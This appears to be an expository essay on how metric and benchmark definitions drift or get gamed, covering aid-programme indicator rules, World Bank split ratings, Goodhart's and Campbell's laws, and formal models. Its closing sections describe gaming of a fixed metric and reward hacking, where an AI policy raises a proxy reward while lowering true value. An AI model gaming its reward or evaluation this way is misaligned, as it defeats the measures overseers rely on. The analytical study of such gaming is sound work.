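# Benchmark drift and whether fixed metric definitions resist reinterpretation and gaming

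## What a metric definition fixes

A metric definition is a written statement of what someone counts, which data they use, and how they calculate the result. Unemployment statistics, school league tables, aid programme progress reports and AI leaderboards all depend on such definitions. So do decisions based on these numbers, such as which charity keeps its grant or whether a company releases an AI model.

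A measure can keep its name for years while its meaning changes. The body that owns it may rewrite the definition or interpret the old wording differently. The records used to calculate it may change. The people or systems being measured may learn to raise the figure without improving at what it is meant to measure. The usual remedy is to fix the definition before anyone has seen a result, and the question is how much this protects against these problems.

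### The parts of a definition

Suppose 200 people enrol in a training scheme. Of these, 160 finish, 120 of the finishers answer a follow-up survey, and 90 of those have jobs. The scheme's "employment rate" could be 45% (90/200), 56% (90/160) or 75% (90/120), and all three are arithmetically correct. If the contract mentions only an employment rate, without defining the denominator, whoever writes the final report can calculate all three and choose which to use.

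Forty people finished but never replied, which adds to the possible figures to report. The 56% figure counts all of them as jobless. If they all had work, the rate among finishers would be 130/160, or 81%. Quoting 75% for all finishers means guessing that those who didn't reply are employed at the same rate as those who did.

A full definition removes most of this freedom. The *indicator* is the observable quantity that stands for a result nobody can measure directly. In this example, having a job on a given date stands for being better able to earn a living. The *data source* is the named record, survey, instrument or test set that supplies the values. Tax records would cover the forty finishers who did not reply, but would miss anyone working for undeclared cash. The *calculation method* is the formula and its rules, including the denominator, the exclusions and the treatment of missing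 answers. The *baseline* is the starting value and the *target* is the value that counts as success, and both depend on the calculation method. Against a target of 50%, the scheme fails if the denominator is enrolments and succeeds if it is finishers. Last year's 65% of survey respondents cannot be the baseline for this year's 56% of finishers, because the denominators differ. Aid agencies record these parts on a form called an indicator reference sheet.

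The definition still leaves some room for interpretation, such as whether four hours a week counts as a job. If 18 of the 90 work that little and a later reader excludes them, the figure falls from 45% to 36%. No drafter foresees every such case, but a careful one can at least settle the choices that change the figure most.

The same gaps occur in AI, where a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave successive releases of four families of chat models the same questions and used a program to look for an answer letter in each reply, which it found about 98.6% of the time on average. The average change in score from one release to the next was 8.00 percentage points when the researchers divided correct answers by readable replies, and 8.93 when they counted unreadable replies as wrong. They reported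 both figures, but if they had not stated either rule, a reader could not have known which figure to compare with a later study.

An AI score also depends on conditions that have no obvious counterpart in a jobs survey. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, sets them out in an equation, which in shortened notation is

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

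Here $Y$ is the recorded score, $\theta_{m,t}$ is the ability of model $m$ at date $t$, and the function $h_{b,v}$ is the instrument, benchmark $b$ in version $v$. The other terms are the prompting or agent protocol $p$, the computing resources $r$ available to the model, the judge or scoring procedure $j$, and error $\varepsilon$. The equation serves as a list of what must stay fixed, or at least be recorded, before anyone compares two scores. Costa does not fit it to data.

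The resource term alone can decide a comparison. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on practical computer tasks. Each agent works through a harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and limits and collects its answers. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a gap of 20 percentage points between harnesses running the same model, GPT-5.4, which closed when the time limit was extended. A metric definition that omits the time limit is therefore open to reinterpretation, just like one that omits the denominator.

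### Four ways for a number to change its meaning

**Revision** is an announced and dated change to the definition. Buchanan and colleagues audited version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, and released the repaired set as version 2.1. Some agents' scores rose by more than ten points, and leaderboard positions moved by up to three places. A rule against changing the definition would have prevented these shifts, but it would also have kept the errors. In one task, for example, the grading code required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention.

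A revised metric needs linking, which means measuring the same subjects with the old and new versions to relate the two scales. Costa did this for two versions of the time horizon, an estimate by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. Across seven systems with both measurements, the slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.206, so a doubling under the old version corresponds to growth of about 2.3 times under the new one. With so few systems, the 95% interval runs from about 2.0 to 2.6. Anyone who joined the two series end to end would mistake part of that difference for progress.

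In **reinterpretation**, someone keeps a definition's wording but reads or applies it differently once results are known or expected, without declaring a revision. In 2020 the British government set a target of 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day. Tom and David Chivers recount in *How to Read Numbers* (2021) that this began as a target for tests carried out and later became one for the capacity to carry them out. When the government announced success, the number of useful tests was far below the reported figure. Fixed definitions are most effective against reinterpretation. If the target had specified "tests with a result returned to the patient", capacity could not have counted. The announcement would still have needed verification, meaning a check against the definition by someone other than the party reporting the number.

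**A change in the data source** can alter a measure even when its definition stays the same. *Still Fresh?* (2026) follows a benchmark that tests how well search systems find answers in the documents of public software projects. One of the projects, LangChain, shrank from 11,037 documents in October 2024 to 3,628 a year later, and its main repository's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. In Terminal-Bench, changes in software packages, web pages or other outside material affected 43% of the defective tasks.

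A drafter can prevent it by naming a dated snapshot as the data source. This keeps the records fixed, but the snapshot ages, and what the records mean can change as the world does. Buchanan and colleagues describe freezing an environment as trading fidelity for reproducibility, and *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists "semantic drift" among the grounds for retiring a test, because language and social conventions change while a frozen dataset does not.

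**Adaptation** is a change in the behaviour of the person, organisation or AI system being measured. The training scheme's contract might define the rate unambiguously as employed finishers divided by all finishers. If staff then dismiss 20 trainees with poor prospects in the last week, the denominator drops to 140 and the rate rises from 56% to 64%, though no more trainees have found work. This is gaming, which means raising the measured value without a matching gain in what it is meant to measure. Changing the denominator would not end it. If the rate counted everyone who enrols, staff would no longer gain by dismissing people late, but they would gain more by turning away applicants with poor prospects. The sociologist Peter Blau described something close to this in a government employment office, where staff rated on how many people they placed concentrated on the easiest cases.

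Adaptation doesn't require bad faith either. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that when many researchers work to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit that benchmark, and the scores overstate what the systems can do elsewhere. A fixed definition cannot stop adaptation, because every step can comply with the text. It may even help adaptation, since a stable target is easier to learn.

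### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The two best-known statements about corrupted measures both date from the mid-1970s, and both concern adaptation.

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated what is now called Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to steer the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", Goodhart said, "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The paper became more widely read when it was reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*. In a later account, reproduced in the blog post *Goodhart's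 law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, and later writers have split the law into named variants.

Unlike the slogan, that account also covers the incentives of the authority that set the target. The evaluated party adjusts its behaviour to meet the target, but the authority also wants to show success and may ignore manipulation it notices. The body that owns a definition therefore won't necessarily protect it.

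The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell presented a version of his argument at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974 and published it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes further than Goodhart's remark because Campbell expected damage to the activity itself as well as to the number.

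Both laws attribute the trouble to using a measure for control, not to vagueness in its definition. One of Campbell's cases shows how little a clear definition helps. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid to teach schoolchildren who had fallen behind, with pay based on the gains in each pupil's test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test, and the wording of the agreement gave this argument some support.

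Both laws rested on thin evidence when first stated. Campbell described his own evidence as mostly anecdotal, and he named measures that had held up fairly well, including the American census and cost-of-living index. He thought the institutions behind them were worth studying. The word "law" therefore overstates both claims, which predict a direction but give no rate and do not explain the exceptions.

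### What "benchmark drift" means

"Benchmark drift" has no settled definition, and current authors apply it to nearly opposite things. Fan and colleagues list it as an index term for a paper about scores that change between model releases while the questions stay the same. The average change was 8 points, compared with about 2.2 points in a simulation with no real change, and nearly half of the changes were downward. Four of the five tests were non-standard variants, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the originals. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) uses the phrase as the heading for a passage about tests becoming less useful, either because leading models approach the maximum score or because developers optimise for them. Barr would replace a benchmark once the five best models average above 90%, run the old and new sets side by side for 90 days, and chain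 the two series together as statisticians do with consumer prices.

Other uses of "drift" are less closely related. *The Wording Effect* (2026) applies the word to a model whose answer flips between right and wrong when someone rewords a problem without changing its meaning, a use that doesn't involve change over time. NHIMG's *Benchmark Drift*, written for computer security staff, defines it as the gap between approved settings and those in use. Spotify's *What is a Metric Drift?* uses the related term "metric drift" for a gradual change in a metric's value, whether or not its meaning changes.

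From here on, benchmark drift means a change over time in what a score means while the measure keeps its name. In Costa's notation, it is a change in the relation between $Y$ and $\theta$. A better model earning a higher score on an unchanged test is not drift, because the score still reflects the model's ability. The changes that Fan and colleagues recorded become drift only when someone keeps quoting an old score under the name of a model family whose current release was never tested on that benchmark. Barr's worn-out tests are a case of drift, because near the ceiling two models of quite different ability can earn almost the same score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats such cases formally, modeling the score as a signal of a model's quality that becomes less precise as a fixed benchmark's validity declines.

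In practice, only $Y$ is visible. A ten-point rise looks the same on a chart whether the model improved, the benchmark's owner repaired some tasks, or the developer trained on the questions. Telling these causes apart requires evidence from outside the series, such as scores for the same systems on both versions of the benchmark, or results on questions that developers have never seen.

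## How aid programmes define indicators and control changes

In aid programmes, the organisation that delivers the work often also reports the results, and its next payment may depend on them. Donors have responded with detailed rules for defining indicators and handling requests to change them. The evidence is mainly those rulebooks and accounts by people who worked under them. It shows which disputes practitioners expected, but not how often they arose or whether the rules prevented them.

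### The indicator reference sheet

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) required a reference sheet for every performance indicator in a programme's monitoring plan or external reports. USAID's *Performance Indicator Reference Sheet (PIRS) Guidance & Template* (25 May 2022) set out for staff what each field must contain. Most of the fields settle in advance questions that people could otherwise dispute once the results are in.

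Under *precise definition*, the drafter had to explain every term, and the guidance gives "effective", "quality", "youth" and "vulnerable" as examples of words too vague to leave undefined. Once a sheet states an age range for "youth", nobody can add a few 32-year-olds to reach the target. For a percentage, the drafter also had to describe the numerator and denominator. That would have settled whether the training scheme's employment rate was a share of those who enrolled or of those who finished. One of USAID's own examples is still ambiguous. It divides the number of learners who demonstrate reading fluency and comprehension by the "total number of learners", which leaves open whether a child who missed the test counts.

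Under *unit of measure*, the drafter had to state whether a number was cumulative. A programme that reports 500 people trained in its first year and 700 in its second has trained 1,200 in total if the figures are annual, but 700 if they are cumulative. For sums of money, the drafter also named the exchange rate, its source and its date, so that nobody could choose a more flattering rate later.

USAID wanted the *data source* described specifically enough for someone else to verify the figures. If a partner organisation supplied the data, the sheet had to state where the partner got them. This prevents a programme from quietly switching from a household survey to clinic registers in a year when the registers show better results. The *method of data collection and construction* covers how staff gather the raw data, who holds them, and the formula for any index built from several components.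 With the formula on file, a programme can't drop an index's weakest component after seeing the scores and still claim to be using the same index.

The drafter gave a month and year for the *baseline*. Without a fixed date, a farming programme could choose a drought year as its starting point and claim credit for the recovery. This protection was incomplete because USAID let drafters leave the baseline unset if they said when and how they would set it.

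Staff listed weaknesses in the data, and their plans for dealing with them, under *known data limitations*. Disclosing a survey's weaknesses at the start makes it harder for a team to bring them up later only to dismiss bad results. The sheet also recorded the dates of data quality assessments and the name of each reviewer.

In the *changes to indicator* field, staff had to describe, date and justify any substantive change to the indicator's definition, method, reporting frequency or name. The sheet also carried the date of its latest update, which works much like the version number on an AI test. A reader who sees a figure jump can therefore check whether the definition changed, but can't tell how much of the jump the change caused, because USAID did not require linking.

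The form also had no field for a target's value, only an optional one for the reasoning behind the target, so readers could not tell from the sheet alone whether a target had been lowered. USAID asked for a completed sheet before data collection "when possible", but the deadline was three months after collection began, so a drafter could see early figures before finishing the definition.

USAID also relaxed its rules over time. Under the 2016 edition of its guidance, the whole sheet had to be consistent across all activities that used an indicator within one country mission, and every activity had to report at the same frequency. By 2022 only the definition had to match, and activities could differ in data source or frequency if the sheet documented the difference. This helps a partner that has good clinic registers but no money for a survey, but two figures with the same name and definition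 may not be safe to add together.

The sheet now documents past practice, because USAID no longer runs aid programmes. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government had eliminated some 5,200 of the agency's 6,200 programmes, according to ABC News' *Secretary of State Rubio says purge of USAID programs complete*. Reuters' *As USAID stops foreign aid* (2025) reported that the agency would officially stop implementing aid on 1 July and pass to the State Department. Formally abolishing the agency still required Congress's approval, according to FedManager's *USAID Cut to Almost Nothing as State Department Takes Over Aid Distribution*.

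Other organisations use much the same fields. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food agency, lists them for its management indicators in the *MR KPIs Methodological Notes Reference*, part of its online monitoring handbook. Each note has a calculation formula, the steps for applying it, a data source, a collection method, a baseline value and known limitations. One field marks the indicator as new, existing or updated. An updated indicator is one that WFP carried over from the previous results framework "with slight revisions". A reader can tell from this label that a series may contain a break, but no field records what changed or why.

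### The DCED Standard

An indicator can have a complete reference sheet and still measure the wrong thing. The Donor Committee for Enterprise Development (DCED), a group of agencies that support business growth in poorer countries, addresses this problem by tying indicators to the programme's logic. Programmes that follow its Standard begin with a results chain, a diagram of how each activity should lead to the next change and eventually to higher incomes or more jobs. Version VIII of the Standard (DCED, 2017) requires programmes to have at least one relevant indicator for every change in the chain and to collect baseline information on all key indicators.

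The Standard proposes three common indicators so that donors can add up results across programmes: the number of people who benefit financially, the net change in their income, and the net change in jobs. It defines a job as 240 days of full-time work in a year, excluding unpaid family labour. This definition would settle how to count the part-time workers in the training scheme. Assuming an eight-hour day, someone who works four hours a week counts as about a tenth of a job, so the 18 people who do so count as roughly two jobs. Programmes may report jobs "saved or sustained" separately, which stops them from switching to that larger category when they have created few new jobs.

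Programmes can pay for an audit against the Standard. Auditors award points for each criterion, and the number available is a fair guide to the committee's priorities. A programme can earn 60 points for its baselines: 10 for having a plan, 20 for a sound plan and 30 for collecting and reporting the information in good time. Defining specific and relevant indicators for every change earns 10. Reviewing the results chains at least once a year earns 20. Reviewing the projections (the programme's estimates of future results) and updating them where relevant earns another 20.

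DCED describes a programme's logic as a working hypothesis, so it expects programmes to change their plans. It advises practitioners to check whether events support the logic or whether they should adjust or even abandon it. USAID also treated change as normal but focused on recording it, and neither organisation asked programmes to keep their measures fixed.

An annual review can hide a shortfall if the programme doesn't keep a record of its earlier projections. A programme might project 1,000 jobs, cut the projection to 600 after a poor second year, and finish with 580. It would then have reached 97% of its latest projection but 58% of its first. Both percentages are useful to a donor, but none of the DCED's scoring criteria requires programmes to keep the old projection or report against it.

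The audit offers some outside scrutiny. According to DCED's *Auditing the monitoring system*, the programme hires two auditors from an approved list, and a wider panel reviews their draft report and scores. DCED names programmes that score at least 85% on the compulsory items, and about a quarter of audits have fallen short. The result is valid for three years and stays confidential unless the programme agrees to publish it. Audits remain in use, with the latest listed in January 2026. Many cover only part of a programme, including one in Pakistan that left out seven older interventions.

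Auditors also check how a programme measures its results, but not the results themselves. A practitioner writing for the consultancy Itad about a successful audit in Ethiopia explains that the auditors reviewed the formulas and methods but collected no primary data. The programme, Enterprise Partners, scored 96%, which by its own account meant acceptable quality "within the boundaries of what the programme has set itself to measure". A high score is therefore some evidence that a programme would notice a change in its results, but it does not verify those results.

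### When payment depends on the indicator

Vague definitions are expensive when a programme pays by results. From the mid-2010s Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), which has since merged into the Foreign Office, paid three groups of charities on this basis to improve water, sanitation and hygiene in 12 countries. The first contracts aimed to reach 4.9 million people. A separate consortium, e-Pact, checked the results, and its staff described what they had learned in *What makes a good indicator for a Payment by Results programme?* (2020). Because they were the verifiers, their account may favour careful verification more than the charities would.

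In many aid programmes, staff agree and revise indicators as the work goes on. In this programme, the indicators, targets and expected results helped determine the value of the contract, so everyone was under pressure to settle them before work started. e-Pact advises agreeing "upfront" on what words such as "improved", "access to" and "reached" mean, because the definitions affect how suppliers work and how much they earn.

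e-Pact give the example of an indicator that counts people with access to a latrine but sets no maximum number of users per latrine. If a charity builds 1,000 latrines and counts five users for each, it can report reaching 5,000 people. If it counts 20 users for each, it can report 20,000, so the cheapest way to hit a target is to build fewer latrines and assume more people use each one. Setting a maximum closes this loophole, but someone has to choose the number. e-Pact recommend consulting local communities about factors such as household size, then negotiating the figure in the contract, since it may cost either side money.

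Combining indicators can also create loopholes. One supplier's handwashing payment was split equally between three independent measures: what people knew, what they said they did, and whether they had the facilities. The supplier could therefore earn a third of the payment if more people reported washing with soap, even if the number of households with soap had not risen.

Some flaws in indicators only appear in use, so e-Pact suggests looking for them in a "dry run", a round of verification during the start-up phase with no payment attached. One indicator in the programme required detailed evidence of attendance at hygiene events. Collecting this evidence became unwieldy, and the parties revised the indicator. Some of those involved began calling the scheme "payment by paperwork".

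Changes after the start are harder to judge, because a revision can improve a measure and raise the reported result at the same time. One indicator counted people who could name at least three critical times for washing their hands. Three of the five recognised times involve childcare or preparing food, so men who do neither were less likely to name three. e-Pact describe a version that requires only two from men, which more closely matches the behaviour the programme was meant to influence. Adopting it midway would also increase the number who pass, even if nobody had learned anything new. They advise the funder, the supplier and the verifier to consider such a change together before the funder and supplier agree to it. The verifier cannot veto the change but can estimate its effect on the figures beforehand.

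The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has similar rules. Its *Payment for Results* (2024, updated in December 2025) defines a disbursement-linked indicator as one that triggers a payment. For each one, the grant documents must name the organisation that supplies the data, the information system the data come from, and the party that verifies them. They must also give the timetable and the methods and cost of checking. USAID's sheet also includes the data source and method, but the Fund adds a verification protocol, including a threshold for reporting errors, such as 5% over-reporting, and the consequences of exceeding it.

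The extra detail is there because of the amounts involved. In one of its examples, the Fund pays $1,000 for each person whose HIV treatment has suppressed the virus, with a target of 5,000 people. Over-reporting by 5% would bring in an extra $250,000. Misreported vaccination coverage has shown that the risk is real, but thorough checking is expensive and can delay payments. Global Fund guidance therefore allows a lighter review of the documents when the evidence is reliable and the risk of over-reporting is low.

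Another example in the same guidance contains an error of the kind that such protocols should catch. A country aims to have 200,000 people on HIV treatment, 20% more than its baseline, so the baseline must be about 167,000. In the example, the country reaches "180,000 additional people" compared with the baseline and misses the target. Taken literally, that would put about 347,000 people on treatment, well above the target. The 180,000 is presumably meant to be the total, which is about 13,000 more than the baseline. If the Fund paid for each additional person, it would pay more than 13 times as much under the literal reading.

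Payment also influences what programmes choose to measure. e-Pact warns that the need for unambiguous figures can lead programmes to choose indicators that are easy to measure over those closest to their purpose. The Global Fund describes the same trade-off. A programme may aim to reduce illness from tuberculosis, but that depends on many things it doesn't control, and a reduction may not show within the life of a grant. Equipment purchases are easy to count but reveal little about health. The Fund suggests starting from the health impact and working back towards the programme's activities until reaching something measurable. A definition that is safe to base payments on may therefore measure something removed from the programme's aim, which is more tempting to overlook when the definition is hard to dispute.

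### How the World Bank rates projects with revised objectives

The World Bank allows revisions but takes them into account in a project's final rating. Bank staff assess each project when it closes, and the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group then reviews the evidence and assigns its own ratings. The group's *Guidance Manual for Independent Evaluation Group Validators*, last revised in May 2024, sets out the rules. The outcome scale runs from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory), and the group's *World Bank Project Ratings* still used six points for most ratings in December 2025.

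When the Bank has formally revised a project's objectives or outcome targets, the reviewer may apply a "split rating". The reviewer rates the whole project against the original objectives, and then rates the whole project again against the revised ones. The two ratings are combined according to the share of the money that the Bank had paid out before and after the revision:

$$R = w R_{\text{original}} + (1-w) R_{\text{revised}}$$

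Here $w$ is the share of the money paid out before the revision, and the reviewer rounds $R$ to the nearest whole number. If a project is rated 2 against its original objectives and 5 against the revised ones, and 30% of the money was paid out before the revision, then $R = 0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 5 = 4.1$, which rounds to 4, or moderately satisfactory. Relevance and efficiency receive one rating each for the whole project, so the gap between 2 and 5 must come from how far the project achieved each set of objectives.

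The date of the revision matters a great deal. With the same two ratings, the outcome could be any of these:

| Money spent before the revision | Weighted value | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7 | 5, satisfactory |
| 30% | 4.1 | 4, moderately satisfactory |
| 60% | 3.2 | 3, moderately unsatisfactory |
| 90% | 2.3 | 2, unsatisfactory |

A team that revises its objectives before spending a sixth of the money gets a 5, the same as if the original objectives had never existed. This is partly reasonable, because early in a project the team knows little about its results and has less opportunity to fit the objectives to them. But spending is only a rough guide to what a team knows. A team that spends most of its money late can discover that its project is failing and lower the targets, and the original rating will have very little weight in the final one.

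The reviewer must also decide whether a change calls for a split rating. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Illustrative Examples for Independent Evaluation Group Validators* (2024), it does if the project lowers its ambition without cutting its budget or adopts a new indicator mainly for convenience. If the new indicator is a better measure of the same objective, the reviewer can judge the whole project by that indicator alone. The distinction is sensible but leaves room for argument, since a team will naturally present its new indicator as the better one.

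An urban services project in Nairobi received a final rating of 4 under this rule, but would have scored 5 if judged by its final targets alone. The original target was to give 100,000 people improved sanitation. The Bank cut this to 10,000 in 2017 and raised it to 14,000 in 2019. The project reached about 49,000 people, which is less than half the original target but nearly five times the first revised one. Across all indicators, the reviewer rated the project 3 against the original targets and 5 against each revised set. The Bank disbursed about a third of the money under each set of targets, so the weighted average was about 4.3 and the final rating was 4.

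The case also shows that a split rating, which combines judgments about two targets, cannot relate two definitions to each other. That would require linking the two measures. In its completion report, the Bank attributed the cut in the sanitation target to a change in methodology under the guidelines for that indicator. If the counting rules did change, the figure of 49,000 people and the original target of 100,000 may not be comparable.

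Rounding can hide the effect of a revised target on a project's rating. In 2019 a health project in Liberia cut its target for the share of newborn deaths reviewed from 80% to 45%, and for the share of maternal deaths reviewed from 80% to 65%. The restructuring paper described the new figures as realistic estimates based on progress to date. The project scored 6 against these targets and 5 against those set in 2017, for a weighted total of about 5.1. Without the 2019 cut the total would have been about 4.6. Both totals round to the published rating of 5, so a reader would have to open the full review to learn that the targets had been lowered.

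### Whether fixed indicators hinder learning

Many practitioners object that strict indicators discourage teams from acting on what they learn. A team that discovers halfway through that its plan was wrong should change it, but may stick to it because its rating depends on the old objectives. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reported that staff thought the Bank's objectives-based ratings were a source of inflexibility and limited the appetite for innovation. It recommended letting teams change course faster and more often. Some charities in DFID's water programme also complained to e-Pact that rigorous monitoring and verification had come at the expense of learning.

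The usual reply is that a programme can change its plan openly and still make comparisons. DCED's *Guidelines for implementing the Standard* say that regular updates to the results chain allow the monitoring framework to evolve as staff learn. The World Bank's management likewise promised to clarify the split rating to encourage earlier and more frequent corrections, and in July 2017 the Bank's Board allowed regional vice presidents to approve changes to a project's objectives.

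The reply is convincing about record-keeping. Writing down the old target, the new one and the reason for the change doesn't stop anyone from learning, and the next team can learn from the record. The objection is stronger when money or a rating is at stake. Under the split rating, if a team inherits a bad objective and corrects it halfway through, the bad score still counts for half of its rating. A donor that wants honest corrections has to accept that some low scores reflect a poor plan that someone was right to abandon.

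Flexibility can also hide gaming. Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), found in its 2018 review, *DFID's approach to value for money in programme and portfolio management*, that DFID often set ambitious targets when designing programmes and then revised them in light of experience. The review also raised concerns about pressure to score programmes optimistically. Oxfam's commentary on the review, *Value for money in UK aid*, suggested that staff might promise too much to win approval, and warned that people might pass off later cuts to targets as adaptive management. ICAI recommended that DFID consider further quality assurance when it set or adjusted targets. The government accepted the recommendation only in part, according to ICAI's follow-up (2019).

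The same ambiguity affects research on whether revisions improve projects. In *Neither Too Little, nor Too Late*, Martin, Leguia Alegria and Han (2026) followed the ratings that World Bank projects receive while they are under way. Ratings rose after a restructuring and stayed higher in later reports, and early restructurings had the most lasting effect. The researchers, who used statistical methods to account for teams choosing when to restructure, conclude that the Bank should treat restructuring as an ordinary part of managing a project. But the Bank rates its own projects, and a higher rating could mean either that the project improved or that its targets became easier. Easier targets are a particular concern when a project's objectives change, and the biggest gains followed "Level I" restructurings, which include such changes.

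No one appears to have published an evaluation of whether reference sheets, DCED audits or split ratings reduce reinterpretation. ICAI's review comes closest. It documents frequent changes to targets but does not compare programmes with and without these controls. A proper test would compare the definitions and targets on file at the start of each programme with those used in its final report, count the undeclared changes, and check whether programmes under stricter rules had fewer. Donors that kept dated copies of their indicator sheets already have much of the material needed.

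## Formal models of a known, fixed metric

A formal model can isolate the effect of a fixed definition, which aid programmes cannot do cleanly because plans, staff and circumstances change along with the indicators. The modeller assumes that the definition never changes and that the evaluated party knows it, so the main remaining threat is that the party adapts to it. The modeller then works out what the party would do. The conclusions hold only where the assumptions do, and many of the assumptions fail in real cases.

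### Rewarding one task out of several

The standard account is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. An employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

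The argument holds however precisely the test in that example is defined. It assumes only that the tasks compete for the worker's effort and that the worker will do some useful work without a bonus. It fails if the tasks support each other, as when practice in reading also helps pupils with science.

In a small worked case, an agent has 10 units of effort. Each unit of honest work adds 1 point to the score and 1 to the real value. Each unit of gaming adds 2 to the score and nothing to the value. With $h$ honest units and $g$ units of gaming,

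$$\text{score} = h + 2g, \qquad \text{value} = h, \qquad h + g = 10.$$

An agent that wants the highest score puts everything into gaming, which gives it a score of 20 and a value of 0. An honest agent produces a value of 10 but also scores 10, half as much as the gaming agent. This happens without anyone revising or reinterpreting the definition, and fixing the definition more firmly would only preserve the two-for-one return on gaming.

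If a verification check cancels gamed points with probability $p$, a unit of gaming earns $2(1-p)$ points on average, so honest work earns more points once $p$ exceeds one half. At $p = 0.4$, gaming still earns 1.2 points a unit. The average score drops to 12 and the value stays at 0, so a weak check reduces the inflation in the score without producing any real work. The agent switches abruptly at one half because every unit of gaming earns the same amount. If each further unit earned less than the last, the agent would mix gaming and honest work.

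A fine lowers the threshold. If the agent also loses 2 points for each gamed unit that the check catches, honest work earns more than gaming once $p$ exceeds a quarter. But suppose the check wrongly flags one honest unit in ten, and each flag cancels the point and deducts 9 more. Honest work then earns nothing on average, so an honest agent has no reason to take part. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, derive such thresholds for organisations that train a shared AI model without pooling their data. Gaming stays profitable if penalties are too low, but penalties that are too high discourage useful cooperation along with gaming. They support this with simulations and an experiment on a standard image dataset, which illustrate the trade-off but don't show what penalty a regulator should set.

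The worked case also assumes that the agent knows $p$ and cares only about its average score. An agent that dislikes risk may become honest at a lower $p$, and one that doubts anybody will check may never become honest.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can lose its connection with a goal, only one of which is gaming by an agent. A stable definition affects them differently. The paper uses the term "regulator" for whoever acts on the metric.

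*Regressional* Goodhart arises because an imperfect metric contains noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores is also selecting for good luck. If true quality and noise are both normally distributed and vary equally, a candidate who scores 10 points above average has a true quality only 5 points above average, on average. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of inexact metric avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores. Both are right, because the discount corrects the estimate of a candidate's quality, but the top scorer may still not be the best candidate. A stable definition helps a little, because if the noise stays about the same size from year to year, analysts can measure it and apply the right discount.

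*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimizing a metric creates conditions in which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for, so a severe storm does more damage than the reading suggests. Keeping the formula unchanged does not prevent this, because the formula no longer tracks the goal under the new conditions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. If the gap is long-tailed, meaning that rare discrepancies are huge, optimizing the measure harder can make the goal worse, not just fail to improve it. A metric's drafter seldom knows the shape of that tail before someone has optimized that far.

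In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind model predicts strong winds will slow the wind. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique weakens the correlation between two tests that both used to reflect it. A fixed definition prevents neither. In one subtype, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the regulator sets the number directly and changes nothing else. The British government came close to this when it began counting testing capacity as tests. A fixed definition with outside verification can block such a move.

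*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In one of the paper's models, the agent chooses its strategy after seeing which metric the regulator has chosen, so a stable and public definition gives the agent the information it needs. In the best-known story, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed", British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. If it happened, people gamed the metric even though "dead cobra" is unusually precise. The Texarkana contractors who taught the answers to the final test are another example.

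These categories sort failures without predicting how often each occurs, and one case can involve several of them.

### When a metric cannot reward a change for the worse

A drafter might hope to write a metric so good that pressure on it never does harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A policy $\pi$ is the system's rule for choosing actions, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Let $J_1$ be the true reward and $J_2$ the proxy, which plays the part of the metric. The pair is hackable if two available policies exist with

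$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would then raise the score and lower the value. If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A change of policy that lowers the value then never raises the score, though one that raises the value may leave the score unchanged.

In their example, a robot cleans any of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the one missing room can never outweigh a room that counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

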